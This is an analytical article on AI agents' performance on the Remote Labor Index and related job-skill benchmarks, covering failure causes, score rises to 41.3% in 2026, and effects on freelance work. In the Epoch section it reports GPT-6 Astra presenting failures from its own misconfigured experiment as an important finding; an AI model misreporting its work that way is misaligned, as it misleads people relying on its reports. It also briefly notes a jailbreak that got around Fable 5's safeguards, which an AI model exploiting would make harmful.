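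But most runs probably cost too little to have been long enough for this to happen often. The Center for AI Safety also found that success rates did not fall on projects that had taken people longer, which is evidence against memory being the main cause. This evidence is not decisive, because human hours are a poor measure of how much an agent has to remember. An agent can finish some long jobs with one page of code, while a shorter job may involve dozens of files.

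The house may have changed between views because an image generator makes each picture separately instead of working from one 3D model. A weak memory for images might also explain it, since GPT-5 got only one of four points for visual working memory but full marks for text. The first explanation is simpler, and Mazeika and colleagues noticed that inconsistencies were especially common when agents used AI generation tools, so the choice of tool may have mattered more than memory.

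People get better at their work by learning from earlier jobs. The freelancers who supplied the projects had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs on Upwork. A designer whose client once sent back a ring with clumsy prongs will probably check the prongs next time. The agents started every project with only what they had learned in training.

There is little evidence that agents failed these projects because they lacked long-term memory. No client commented on a draft, and no project continued for days or weeks, so an agent could not have failed by forgetting feedback. The best score has since risen sixfold, though the center's description of its 2026 set-up doesn't mention any memory carried over between projects. A lack of long-term memory may still be a serious handicap in a permanent job, where an employee has to learn how a company works.

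### The tools and habits of a trade

Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University, who worked with Wang but not on the RLI, told the Post that agents also fail because they do not use the tools an expert would. A designer who needs a picture of a product models it in a 3D program, while an AI system usually tries to produce the picture by writing code, because its developers have trained it mainly on text and programming.

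Wang and colleagues found that agents worked by writing programs 93.8% of the time, even for design, although all of them could use a mouse and keyboard. To make a company's web page, one version of OpenHands drew the picture with a basic Python graphics library. The people in the study used applications such as Excel, PowerPoint and the design tool Figma.

Drawing with code could easily produce the child-like pictures in the RLI, since the simplest way to code a picture of a person is to put a circle on top of a rectangle. Working in code may also have caused some of the unusable files. Agents handle formats such as HTML and Markdown well, but clients tend to want Word documents and PowerPoint slides, and Wang and colleagues found that converting between the two kinds of format often caused failures.

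Professionals also know what clients expect without being told. Two of the three people who made the web page in Wang's study adapted it for phones and tablets, while every agent made a version that worked only on a laptop. People also often offered several solutions to an open-ended task such as a logo. In the RLI, a common AI mistake was to deliver an ordinary image when the brief asked for vector graphics, which store a picture as outlines so that a printer can enlarge it without blurring. In these cases the agent either ignored the instruction or did not understand why the format mattered.

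Wang and colleagues also ran a small trial that came close to removing a single weakness. They took scanned bills that an agent had failed to process correctly and gave it a description of how a person had done the job. The person had opened the bills one at a time, copied the figures from each, and then combined them in a spreadsheet. This time the agent got it right. Apparently it could already read the bills well enough but had lacked a sensible procedure.

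On a different task, the same kind of help made no difference. The agent already seemed to know the steps but could not navigate the folders. When a person collected the files for it, it finished the analysis correctly. These are individual cases from outside the RLI, so they show only that an agent can fail at one job because it lacks a method and at another because it lacks a practical skill.

Working through code is not always a disadvantage. Sonnet 4.5's visualisation succeeded because code suited the task, and GPT-5 did no better in the RLI when it had a screen and mouse. An agent would gain very little from opening the designer's program without knowing how to use it.

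### Faults that came from the test itself

The researchers' set-up may have caused some of the failures that they attribute to the models, through the time limit, the short clips from Veo 3 and the speech tool. The researchers told agents to use OpenAI's tts-1 for speech, so the robotic voice-overs that evaluators complained about may reflect that tool's limits more than the agents' judgement.

This does not fully excuse the agents, since a competent one would have noticed that an eight-second video was too short and told the client it could not finish. But a weak model or a weak tool can cause the same failure, and the written reasons for rejection do not show which one did.

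Hausenloy told the Post that the key question in AI is whether agents need small adjustments or fundamental breakthroughs to do real work. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expect that closing the remaining gaps in general intelligence will mostly take ordinary research and engineering. Adam Khoja also helped write the RLI paper and *A Definition of AGI*, and Hendrycks contributed to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, so the people who stress these weaknesses do not necessarily expect them to last.

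A more direct test of the causes would rerun failed projects, such as the apartment plan, and give the agent one kind of help at a time. One run could provide the position of every wall as text, which would remove most of the need for vision. Another could provide an evaluator's list of mistakes and time to correct them, and a third could provide a professional's description of the steps. If few plans succeeded with the wall positions but many did with the list of mistakes, poor checking would be the main problem.

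## What raised the best score to 15.8%

After October 2025, Scale Labs kept testing new agents on the Remote Labor Index. The best score rose slightly until July 2026, when the Center for AI Safety published results for three new models tested in a much improved set-up. The best of them, Fable 5, reached 15.8%. By November a newer Anthropic model, Fable 5.2, had reached 41.3%.

| Agent | Score published | Set-up | Projects passed | Automation rate | 95% interval |
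|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | Finished product | 6 | 2.5% | 1.2% to 5.3% |
| Manus 1.6 Max | Before July 2026 | Finished product | 7 | 2.92% | 1.4% to 5.9% |
| Opus 4.5 | Before July 2026 | First upgraded scaffold | 9 | 3.75% | 2.0% to 7.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Before July 2026 | Claude Cowork | 10 | 4.17% | 2.3% to 7.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | Codex CLI, with critic | 15 | 6.25% | 3.8% to 10.1% |
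| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | Claude Code, with critic | 20 | 8.33% | 5.5% to 12.5% |
| Fable 5 | July 2026 | Claude Code, with critic | 38 | 15.8% | 11.8% to 21.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | By November 2026 | Unclear | 50 | 20.8% | 16.2% to 26.4% |
| Opus 5.5 | By November 2026 | Unclear | 51 | 21.3% | 16.5% to 26.9% |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Unclear | 99 | 41.3% | 35.2% to 47.6% |

The project counts come from multiplying the published percentages by 240, and the intervals use Wilson's formula.

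The results before July are weak evidence of progress. Opus 4.6 passed four more projects than Manus, which had passed four more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a lead of that size is too small to rule out luck. Newer models also did not always do better. The Decoder points out that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, behind much older systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed six projects at one setting and five at another.

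Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between Opus 4.8 and Manus in the July scores. If the two had no successes in common, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 less than 1% of the time. Any shared successes would make chance even less likely.

### The July 2026 set-up

In 2025 the team ran most models on scaffolds it configured itself. By July 2026 it was using the model developers' own products, Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex CLI for OpenAI's. Programmers use these command-line tools to have a model write, run and correct code.

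The team added a way for the agent to control the screen. The agent took a screenshot, clicked or typed, and took another to see what happened. It could write a program to build a 3D model and then open the result in a design application to look at it.

Each agent worked on a Linux computer with more than 30 professional programs already installed. According to the Center for AI Safety, the programs included Blender and FreeCAD for 3D work, Inkscape for vector graphics, Kdenlive for video, MuseScore for sheet music and LibreOffice for documents.

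Each agent also had up to 24 hours per project, compared with a default of one hour on the October computer-use scaffold. In the earbuds project, that would allow at most 72 seconds to render each image, instead of three seconds. The team also supplied an Nvidia A100, a powerful graphics processor that speeds up rendering and video encoding, for jobs that needed it.

The models also ran at a high reasoning setting, which lets them produce more intermediate text before acting. The extra computing costs more, but it gives the models more opportunity to plan a job and notice problems.

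### How the critic agent works

In the July set-up, one agent, the *worker*, made the files, and a separate agent, the *critic*, reviewed them as a demanding client would.

In the engagement ring project, the worker would build the 3D model, render it in both colours of gold and submit the files for review. The critic would read the brief, open the files and take screenshots. It might find that the stone has the wrong shape or that the yellow-gold picture is missing. The worker would correct the model, render it again and resubmit the files. They would repeat this until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out.

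A critic should be good at catching empty files, missing pictures and videos that are far too short, all of which were common in 2025. It is probably worse at catching subtle faults. A critic as lenient as the center's automated judge would often approve work that a client would refuse. A larger budget would not help in those cases, because the loop ends when the critic approves the work.

The center says the loop was especially useful and improves results. It also calls its changes to the developers' tools minor, but adding a second agent that can repeatedly send work back seems like more than a minor change. A person who gives Claude Code a brief doesn't automatically get this kind of review, so the July scores are closer to what a skilled user could achieve than to what an ordinary customer would get on a first attempt.

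### What the larger budgets mean

The team raised the limit per project from $30 in October to $50 for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and to $150 for Fable 5.

Actual spending probably rose much more, from an average of $2.34 in October. The center did not publish an average for July, but it says most Fable 5 projects needed more than the standard budget to finish. This suggests that a typical Fable 5 run cost more than $50, over 20 times the October average.

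The median project in the index cost $200 when a professional did it, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a single attempt. If prices follow the log-normal curve the researchers describe, roughly two in five projects cost less than $150. For those projects, an agent that used its whole budget would cost more than the freelancer.

A client would also have to pay for failed attempts. If Fable 5 cost an average of $50 on each of the 240 projects, the total would be $12,000, or about $316 for each of its 38 successes. At the full $150 per project, the total would be $36,000, or about $947 per success, which is more than the average human price of $632.60. Manus's six successes would have cost about $94 each at the October average, so the rise in the automation rate probably came with a higher cost per accepted project.

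### How much came from better models

A new model and a new set-up arrived together in July, so the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% combines their effects. Running an older model in the new set-up could separate them, but Scale Labs lists no such run in its ranking. The only result it lists for Opus 4.6 is with Claude Cowork, a ready-made agent from Anthropic.

The best available evidence on what raised the score is the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Both ran in Claude Code with the same programs, time limit and kind of critic, but Fable 5 passed 38 projects and Opus 4.8 passed 20. Even if they passed none of the same projects, two equally capable models would differ by at least this much by chance less than 3% of the time.

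Fable 5 had three times the budget of Opus 4.8, but it also cost twice as much to use, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The larger budget therefore bought only about one and a half times as much text from the model. The center also set the limits so that they would not stop too many runs. The extra budget may have helped Fable 5 complete some projects, but most of the 18-project gap probably came from the better model.

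The earlier doubling, from 10 projects with Opus 4.6 to 20 with Opus 4.8, is much harder to explain. Opus 4.8 was a newer model, and it also had the critic and the rest of the July set-up. Either change could have caused most of the improvement, and some of it could be luck.

As a rough estimate, suppose the set-up caused the whole doubling between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 and also doubled Fable 5's score. Without it, Fable 5 would have passed 19 projects, or about 8%. That is still more than three times Manus's score, so better models would account for a large part of the rise even then.

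The estimate could be wrong if a good set-up helps a strong model more than a weak one, which is plausible. A strong model can use 24 hours and a detailed complaint about a misplaced wall to fix the drawing, but a model that cannot recognise the mistake gains little from either. The first scaffold upgrade fits this idea, since Opus 4.5 still passed only nine projects with more software and a longer time limit. Some of Fable 5's successes would then have required both the model and the set-up, so it would make little sense to credit them to just one.

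Scores on another benchmark, OSWorld, also suggest that the models themselves improved. OSWorld tests how well agents operate ordinary computer programs, and Clark reports that the best scores rose from about 30% in July 2025 to about 75% in June 2026. But on the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, Opus 4.8 fully completed only 20.6%. It therefore may not have been able to reliably use the screen and mouse it was given in the RLI.

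Running Opus 4.6 in the July set-up would largely show whether the set-up or the newer model explains its gap with Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.6 passed about 20 projects, the set-up could explain the whole gap. If it still passed about ten, the newer model would explain most of it. At $50 per project, the run would cost at most $12,000, and evaluation would take about 137 hours at the 2025 pace. Running Fable 5 on the October scaffold would be just as useful, because it would show how much a strong model can do with an hour and no critic.

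### Why the first reports gave 16.1%

The center originally announced a score of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on 218 projects. The US government had interrupted the test by forcing Anthropic to withdraw the model three days after its release. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around the model's safeguards.

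The published percentages are consistent with 35 successes for Fable 5, or 16.1% of 218 projects. If it had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6% (35 of 240), still well above Opus 4.8's 8.3%.

The missing projects were unlikely to change the result much. The center said they were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 新智元. If they had all been animation jobs, for example, the first 218 would have been a less reliable guide to the full score.

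The later figure of 15.8% is consistent with 38 successes in 240 projects (15.83%). Fable 5 would then have passed three of the remaining 22 (13.6%), close to its success rate on the others. The team may not have finished every project, since 37 out of 234 also rounds to 15.8%. But 240 is the most likely denominator because Scale Labs ranks Fable 5 alongside agents that attempted the full set.

### What improved in three projects

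The center published work by GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on three projects alongside the professionals' versions. It judges that a client would reject all three of Fable 5's deliverables, although they are better than earlier AI work.

The crude prongs on Fable 5's engagement ring matter more than they would on many other rings, because a marquise-cut stone has two sharp ends that chip easily, which jewellers usually protect with specially shaped prongs. A jeweller would have to redesign the prongs before making the ring from the 3D model.

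The tree-care advertisement has to take viewers through the company's process and build trust in the brand. The center compares the models' versions of the introduction, a customer consultation and a safety scene, and finds that newer models produce better-looking pictures and smoother movement that follows the voice-over more closely. The center doesn't specify what is still wrong with Fable 5's version, but an advertisement can include every scene in the brief and still look too amateurish to show customers.

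The newer AI models also do better on the apartment project. They draw more accurate floor plans and build more detailed 3D models of the bathroom, and Fable 5 does best at both. Again the center gives no specific reason for rejecting Fable 5's work, but the project requires so many files that a misplaced wall or missing technical plan could be enough to fail it.

None of this progress adds to the automation rate, and the center's July announcement gives no Elo scores that would reflect it. The announcement also doesn't break down Fable 5's 38 successes by type of work. They could be mostly coding and simple graphics, or they could include many of the 3D and video projects that the earlier agents failed at. The consequences for freelancers would be quite different in each case.

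### Fable 5.2 and the November scores

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and included the RLI among its benchmark results. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, the analyst Hinchcliffe (2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. All three percentages match whole numbers of projects out of 240. Fable 5.2 completed 99 projects, compared with six for the best agent a year earlier.

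This increase is much too large to be luck, but as with the July results, it is unclear what budgets and scaffolds the agents had. If Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 ran in similar conditions, most of the gap between them came from the models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) is dated 22 September, so the company released the two models only seven weeks apart.

Better vision may have helped. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the model's improvements, along with coding and reasoning, and the RLI researchers had blamed poor visual understanding for many of the 2025 failures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that some benchmarks show minimal gains over Opus 5.5 but singles out the RLI gain as large and important. This suggests that Fable 5.2 improved most at something these projects require, though it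 isn't clear from the scores what that was.

Hinchcliffe estimates that the best RLI score has doubled about every three months, and warns against projecting this pace far into the future. The pace cannot last long, because one more doubling would bring the score to about 83% and a second would take it past 100%. Fable 5.2 still failed 141 of the 240 projects, and the projects that remain may be harder for AI than those already completed. There do not yet seem to be published scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4.

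## Why other tests of job skills gave much higher scores

In the autumn of 2025, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI), while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat professionals in 47.6% of comparisons in GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations. GPT-5, which was tested on both, had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7% on the RLI, so the gap was not simply due to Opus 4.1 being a better model.

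The gap remained in February 2026, when Brand and Burnham listed the best scores on three tests: 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the RLI. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, tests banking, consulting and legal tasks. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 earned both the 30% and the 4%.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Finished freelance projects | Professionals, drawing on their own work | Professionals, who wrote new tasks |
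| Number of tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Usual output | Images, video, 3D models, sound | Documents and spreadsheets | Short written answers |
| Information supplied | Only what the job needs | Only what the job needs | Much more than the job needs |
| Judge | People, who know which work is human | Experts, who see unlabelled work | An AI model with a checklist |
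| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

### How GDPval works

OpenAI started from the whole US economy, rather than from a freelance marketplace as the RLI team did. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, they chose the mainly computer-based occupations whose workers earn the most in total. They identified computer work using O\*NET, the database of occupations that the RLI team rejected as too general.

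Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a customer. The AI gets the customer's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and delivers an Excel file. In another, a government service representative has to write an email answering a question about a retirement savings plan.

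GDPval includes some design files, video and audio, but Brand and Burnham describe its content as mostly research and writing. At least half of the 220 public tasks require exactly one file, whereas the RLI's apartment project requires at least 25. The median public task takes a professional five hours and is worth about $175. The median RLI project takes more than twice as long but is worth nearly the same amount.

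For the main results, each model attempted every public task three times, and three experts from the relevant occupation compared each attempt with a professional's work. That makes nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the AI won or tied.

GPT-5.2 Pro later scored 74%, the figure in Brand and Burnham's list, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Mercor's GDPval leaderboard has since shown a top score of 79.9% on the 220 public tasks. Mercor may grade the work differently from OpenAI, so the higher score does not necessarily mean that the models have improved.

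A model with a high GDPval score may still save professionals little time. Professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do one of the public tasks and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. Suppose a professional lets GPT-5 try first, which takes about 5 minutes, and redoes the task whenever the result is worse than human work. With a win rate of 39%, the average time is 5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is only 11% less than the professional would need without AI, although GPT-5 works about 90 times faster than a person.

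### GDPval's pass mark was not easier

GDPval's standard is close to the RLI's, so leniency is unlikely to explain its higher scores. In both tests, people compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the AI succeeds if its work is at least as good. GDPval may even be stricter, since work that a client would accept still loses if an expert grader prefers the human version.

Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review a sample of GPT-5's losses. The experts rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, and thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's in 23%. The remaining 48% or so were acceptable but worse than the professional's. If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, only about 18% of all its work was unfit to use. Had the graders judged only whether the work was usable, GPT-5 would have scored about 82% instead of 39%, and the gap with the RLI would have been wider.

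GDPval's experts often disagreed, and random disagreement may have let weaker models win somewhat more often than they should have. But GPT-4o, a much older model, won only 12.5% of the time. Even if all of its wins were judging errors, such errors would explain only a small part of GPT-5's 39% win rate.

Overly harsh judging on the RLI cannot explain the gap either. Even if Manus's true rate were about 8%, the highest consistent with the researchers' checks, it would be far below the leading models' scores on GDPval.

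### Length and the time-horizon method

RLI projects are much longer than GDPval tasks. On GDPval, win rates were highest on tasks that take a person less than two hours and fell steadily on longer ones.

Researchers often summarise this pattern as a *time horizon*, the length of job that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Job length is the time a skilled person needs, however fast the model works. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, popularised the method in 2025 with tests of mostly software tasks.

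To find a model's time horizon, researchers measure how long people take on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to its successes:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%. If a model has a horizon of two hours and *b* is 1, it completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

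When the Center for AI Safety tried this on the RLI, the curve fitted badly, because success did not fall with length.

Suppose a model passes 15% of three-hour projects and 17% of 45-hour projects. The curve through those two points reaches 50% at a horizon of about 17 billion years, and the model would pass more than half of projects only if they were even longer. If the two percentages are swapped, the horizon is about three nanoseconds. Both answers are absurd, and which one comes out depends on a difference of two percentage points that could easily be luck.

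The method assumes that work that takes people longer is harder for AI. The center considers this accurate for coding, where a long job usually has more steps that can go wrong. But the assumption fails when a test mixes many trades, because a model can fail a short job in one trade and pass a long job in another. A trained musician can transcribe a short piece of music fairly quickly, but a model that can't judge pitch will fail however short the piece is. A programmer may need hours to code an interactive chart that a current model can finish in minutes.

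This also means length may still matter within each trade. A long coding project could be harder for a model than a short one, but the effect would not appear in the overall figures if most of the short projects were music or drawing.

The sample is also small, since only about 202 of the 240 projects have a reported time. If these were split into four equal groups, Fable 5 would have about eight successes in each at its overall rate of 15.8%. Each group's rate would then have a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, so a modest decline across the groups could go undetected.

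A large effect of task length would be harder to hide. If project times follow the log-normal curve that the researchers describe, about 65 projects (27%) took a professional less than five hours, which is the median time for GDPval's public tasks. If GDPval's scores were high mainly because its tasks are short, models should have done far better on these projects than on the rest of the index, but they did not.

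### Written answers in APEX-Agents

APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three tests but not the highest scores. In one task, the agent calculates what a company's payments to shareholders would be worth today if the company became a real estate investment trust. The company's documents and a spreadsheet for the calculation are in a file system that also contains material about unrelated companies and projects, so the agent has to find the right files. On the RLI, everything in the inputs folder belongs to the project.

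About nine in ten APEX-Agents tasks end in a written answer. The agent has to find the right documents, reason correctly and report the result, but it doesn't have to produce anything that looks or sounds professional. This is a better explanation than partial credit for why Opus 4.6 scored 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the RLI, because an AI judge checks each answer against a list of facts and the agent passes only if it gets all of them right.

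Mercor's developers also used language models to make the tasks harder during review. The 30% score therefore depends partly on how hard they chose to make the test, and ordinary two-hour tasks from the same offices might have produced a higher one. Brand and Burnham suspect that an awkward set-up lowered the score further. The agents had to manage 79 special tools, many of which only repackaged common programming tools that the models probably already knew how to use.

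Scores have risen quickly since. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* later listed Fable 5 at 53.2% and Fable 5.1 at 55.7%, apparently for the investment banking tasks alone. Fable 5 scored 15.8% on the RLI, so the gap between the two kinds of work was still large, though proportionally smaller than before.

### Paid coding jobs in SWE-Lancer

Of these tests, SWE-Lancer, which Miserendino and colleagues at OpenAI published in February 2025, has the task source most similar to the RLI's. It has more than 1,400 software jobs from Upwork, worth $1 million in total and priced from $50 for fixing a bug to $32,000 for building a new feature. The model writes the code for some jobs and, for others, acts as a manager who chooses between freelancers' proposals.

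For a coding job, the model gets the client's description of the problem and the existing program. Automated tests then click through the changed program as a user would, to check whether the fault is gone. Experienced engineers reviewed these tests beforehand. The model gets no credit for a partial fix.

The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 26.2% of the coding jobs in the public part of the test. Eight months later its much newer successor, Sonnet 4.5, completed 2.1% of the RLI. Both tests use real jobs and prices from the same marketplace, and both count only finished work. So neither the use of real freelance jobs nor the lack of partial credit can explain why the RLI is so much harder.

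SWE-Lancer and RLI differ in what the model has to produce and how it is graded. Code is text, and a model can run it and read the error message. SWE-Lancer's automatic tests also check only whether the program works, so they would pass a working fix that a client might reject because other programmers can't understand it. An RLI evaluator can reject an advertisement simply because it looks amateurish, and the agent has no automatic check that would detect this in advance.

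### Why 65% can mean no finished task

In 2026 Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work. In the first test, described in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February), the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of his regular tasks, and they failed all of them.

The larger version followed in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each of the six models got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

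*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task to the AI. None of the work was good enough to use as it was, and a manager would have rejected it or sent it back for changes if an employee had submitted it.

These two results are compatible because a task has many requirements, and missing one can be enough to spoil it. If a model has a 65% chance of meeting each of ten requirements, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 1.3% of the time. In practice successes and mistakes tend to cluster, so the true figure would be higher, but a model could still average 65% without finishing any task.

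Some requirements are also harder to meet than others. In one of the research tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a trial experiment on other AI models but set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. The report would have been misleading even if most of the experiment had been correct. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but crammed so much into its chart that it was hard to read.

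GPT-6 Astra passed 20.8% of the projects in the RLI but failed all 11 tasks at Epoch. With so few tasks, this could be bad luck, because a model with a true success rate of 20.8% would fail all 11 about 8% of the time. Hong and colleagues had also removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If they had kept it, Fable 5.1 would probably have succeeded at one task in 12. Removing tasks that models can already do is a sensible way to keep a small test useful, but it pushes the success rate towards zero.

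The November results are harder to attribute to luck. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, including Fable 5.2, which had just passed 41.3% of the RLI's projects. An employee's work depends more than a freelancer's on judgement and on knowing how the organisation does things. A freelance client mostly wants the files listed in the brief, and for many jobs a competent, ordinary version is enough.

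### Harder tests across many fields

By late 2026 the RLI no longer had the lowest scores. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 19.3%. Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, well under half its score on the RLI.

GDPx is hard partly because its developers at the research firm SemiAnalysis wanted it to be. They chose fields in which they expect the most advanced models to matter most, and left out others such as government and real estate. They criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam, another test that covers a broad range of work, for choosing fields by their share of GDP or from O\*NET, because AI's effects are spread unevenly across the economy. That is a good reason to build a different test, but broader tests are still useful for researchers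 who want to know how much ordinary work AI can do.

Safety filters on the strongest models also lowered the GDPx scores by sometimes blocking tasks in biology and cybersecurity. But Kan and colleagues found the legal and financial tasks extremely difficult for models too, and in those fields a model normally gets no credit for partly correct work. APEX-Agents covers the same two fields, and Fable 5.1 scored more than 50% on it, apparently in banking. Scores on tests of similar professions can therefore differ widely depending on which tasks the developers pick.

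### Which differences explain most of the gap

GPT-5 scored more than 20 times as high on GDPval as on the RLI, probably mainly because the two tests cover different kinds of work. GDPval consists largely of documents and spreadsheets, while about 69% of RLI projects are visual or audio work, in which the 2025 models had trouble seeing or hearing their own mistakes. The RLI's exclusion of most writing made this difference larger. The tests have similar pass marks, and project length explains little of the gap, because models did no better on the RLI's shorter projects.

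Mazeika and colleagues similarly write that GDPval shows AI close to human level on tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, but does not measure whether AI can complete whole projects. The first claim is plausible, though it understates GDPval's scope, since professionals wrote separate tasks for each occupation. The second is less convincing, because a price quote or an insurance report is also a complete piece of work that someone could pay for.

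However, AI does not always do well on text. On GDPval tasks that ended in plain text, even the best model's win rate was low, and Claude did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. The plain-text tasks came from different occupations, so something other than the format may have made them hard. A more careful explanation is that models did well on documents they could build with code and check by reading, and badly on work that needs a trained eye or ear.

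The agents' set-ups probably matter less, at least for documents. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 detailed instructions to convert its finished files into images and inspect them, which raised the share of deliverables it checked this way from 15% to 97%. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, but the win rate rose by just five percentage points. In 3D and video work, where rendering takes hours and the right software is essential, a poor set-up could have lowered the agents' scores more, but nobody has measured by how much.

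Skill at operating a computer doesn't seem to be enough either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for the model, which completed only about a fifth of the RLI projects. The OSWorld score may include credit for partly finished tasks, so the difference could be smaller than it looks.

Vague instructions make AI models do worse, but how much worse is not known. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened their prompts to an average of 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure or how to format the result, and GPT-5 did worse. The earbuds client in the RLI left far more than that for a designer to work out. But other RLI briefs are very detailed, and the agents failed at most of those too.

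The number of files in a project is another possible cause, since one bad file can make the whole delivery fail. If this were a major cause, we would expect longer projects to fail more often, because they presumably tend to have more files. They don't, though the mixture of trades could be hiding the effect here as well.

The results for Fable 5.2 could show how much of the gap comes from the kind of work, because 99 successes are enough to compare different kinds. Its published total of 41.3% would fit a pass rate of about 70% on projects outside the visual and audio fields and 28% on projects within them. Its rate on the first group would then be close to the best GDPval scores, and the kind of work would explain nearly all of the gap. If it passed about 41% of both groups, the gap would need another explanation, perhaps the vaguer briefs or the number of files.

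## What the automation rate says about jobs and freelance earnings

Freelancers could earn less and companies could employ fewer people even while the automation rate is low, because AI can reduce the amount of paid work without finishing any project by itself.

### An agent that halves the work and scores zero

Suppose a designer charges $200 for a floor plan that takes 12 hours. An agent drafts the plan but puts two walls in the wrong place and leaves out the furniture. A client would reject it, so the project counts as a failure in the Remote Labor Index. But the designer can check and correct the draft in six hours instead of 12 and sell the finished plan.

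An agent that saved half the human time on each of the 240 projects but completed none would have an automation rate of 0%. Mazeika and colleagues put the total human time for the projects at more than 6,000 hours, so this agent would save over 3,000. Manus, the top-scoring agent, completed six projects, which would have saved about 173 hours if they were of average length. The agent with the 0% rate could therefore save more than 17 times as much work as Manus.

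Whether the designer or the client benefits depends on the price. If the designer still charges $200, hourly pay rises from about $17 to $33. If competitors use the same agent and the price drops to $100, the client saves $100 and the designer's hourly pay returns to about $17. The designer then needs twice as many projects to earn the same income.

This example is invented, and the RLI provides no data on how often a failed project contains a useful draft. An empty file saves no time, and a neat plan of the wrong apartment could even slow the designer down.

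Researchers use a separate measure, called *exposure*, for partial help. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the most widely used version, which a team led by OpenAI researchers calculated in 2023. A task counts as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs for it without lowering the quality. The designer's work is fully exposed by that rule, although the agent's automation rate is zero.

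The 2023 scores imply that 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to AI, and that 19% have at least half exposed. These figures are consistent with an automation rate of 2.5%, because AI can help with some of a worker's tasks without being able to complete a whole commission. Lund and colleagues also point out that the RLI records what agents have done, while exposure scores are estimates by people and models, based on task descriptions, of what AI could do.

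### How people interpreted the score

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues concluded that AI systems were "far from capable" of doing the range of remote work by themselves, which was a fair description of the agents of the time. Scale AI and much of the press went further and took the result as a sign that AI was not close to automating jobs. One low score is a poor basis for that forecast, and just over a year later the best score was 41.3%.

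In a July 2026 statement, the Center for AI Safety stressed how quickly the automation rate had risen, from 2.5% to 15.8%. The statement also cited a count of layoffs by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of the year. The center used such data to build an online dashboard that estimates the wages each US state has lost.

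The two numbers appear together, but neither explains the other. The companies did not say they had replaced people with agents that could pass the RLI, and a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. The center acknowledges that its dashboard omits new jobs, productivity gains and people who find other work. These omissions can be large. For example, an engineer who loses a $90,000 job and finds an equally paid one after three months loses $22,500 in wages, a quarter of the annual salary.

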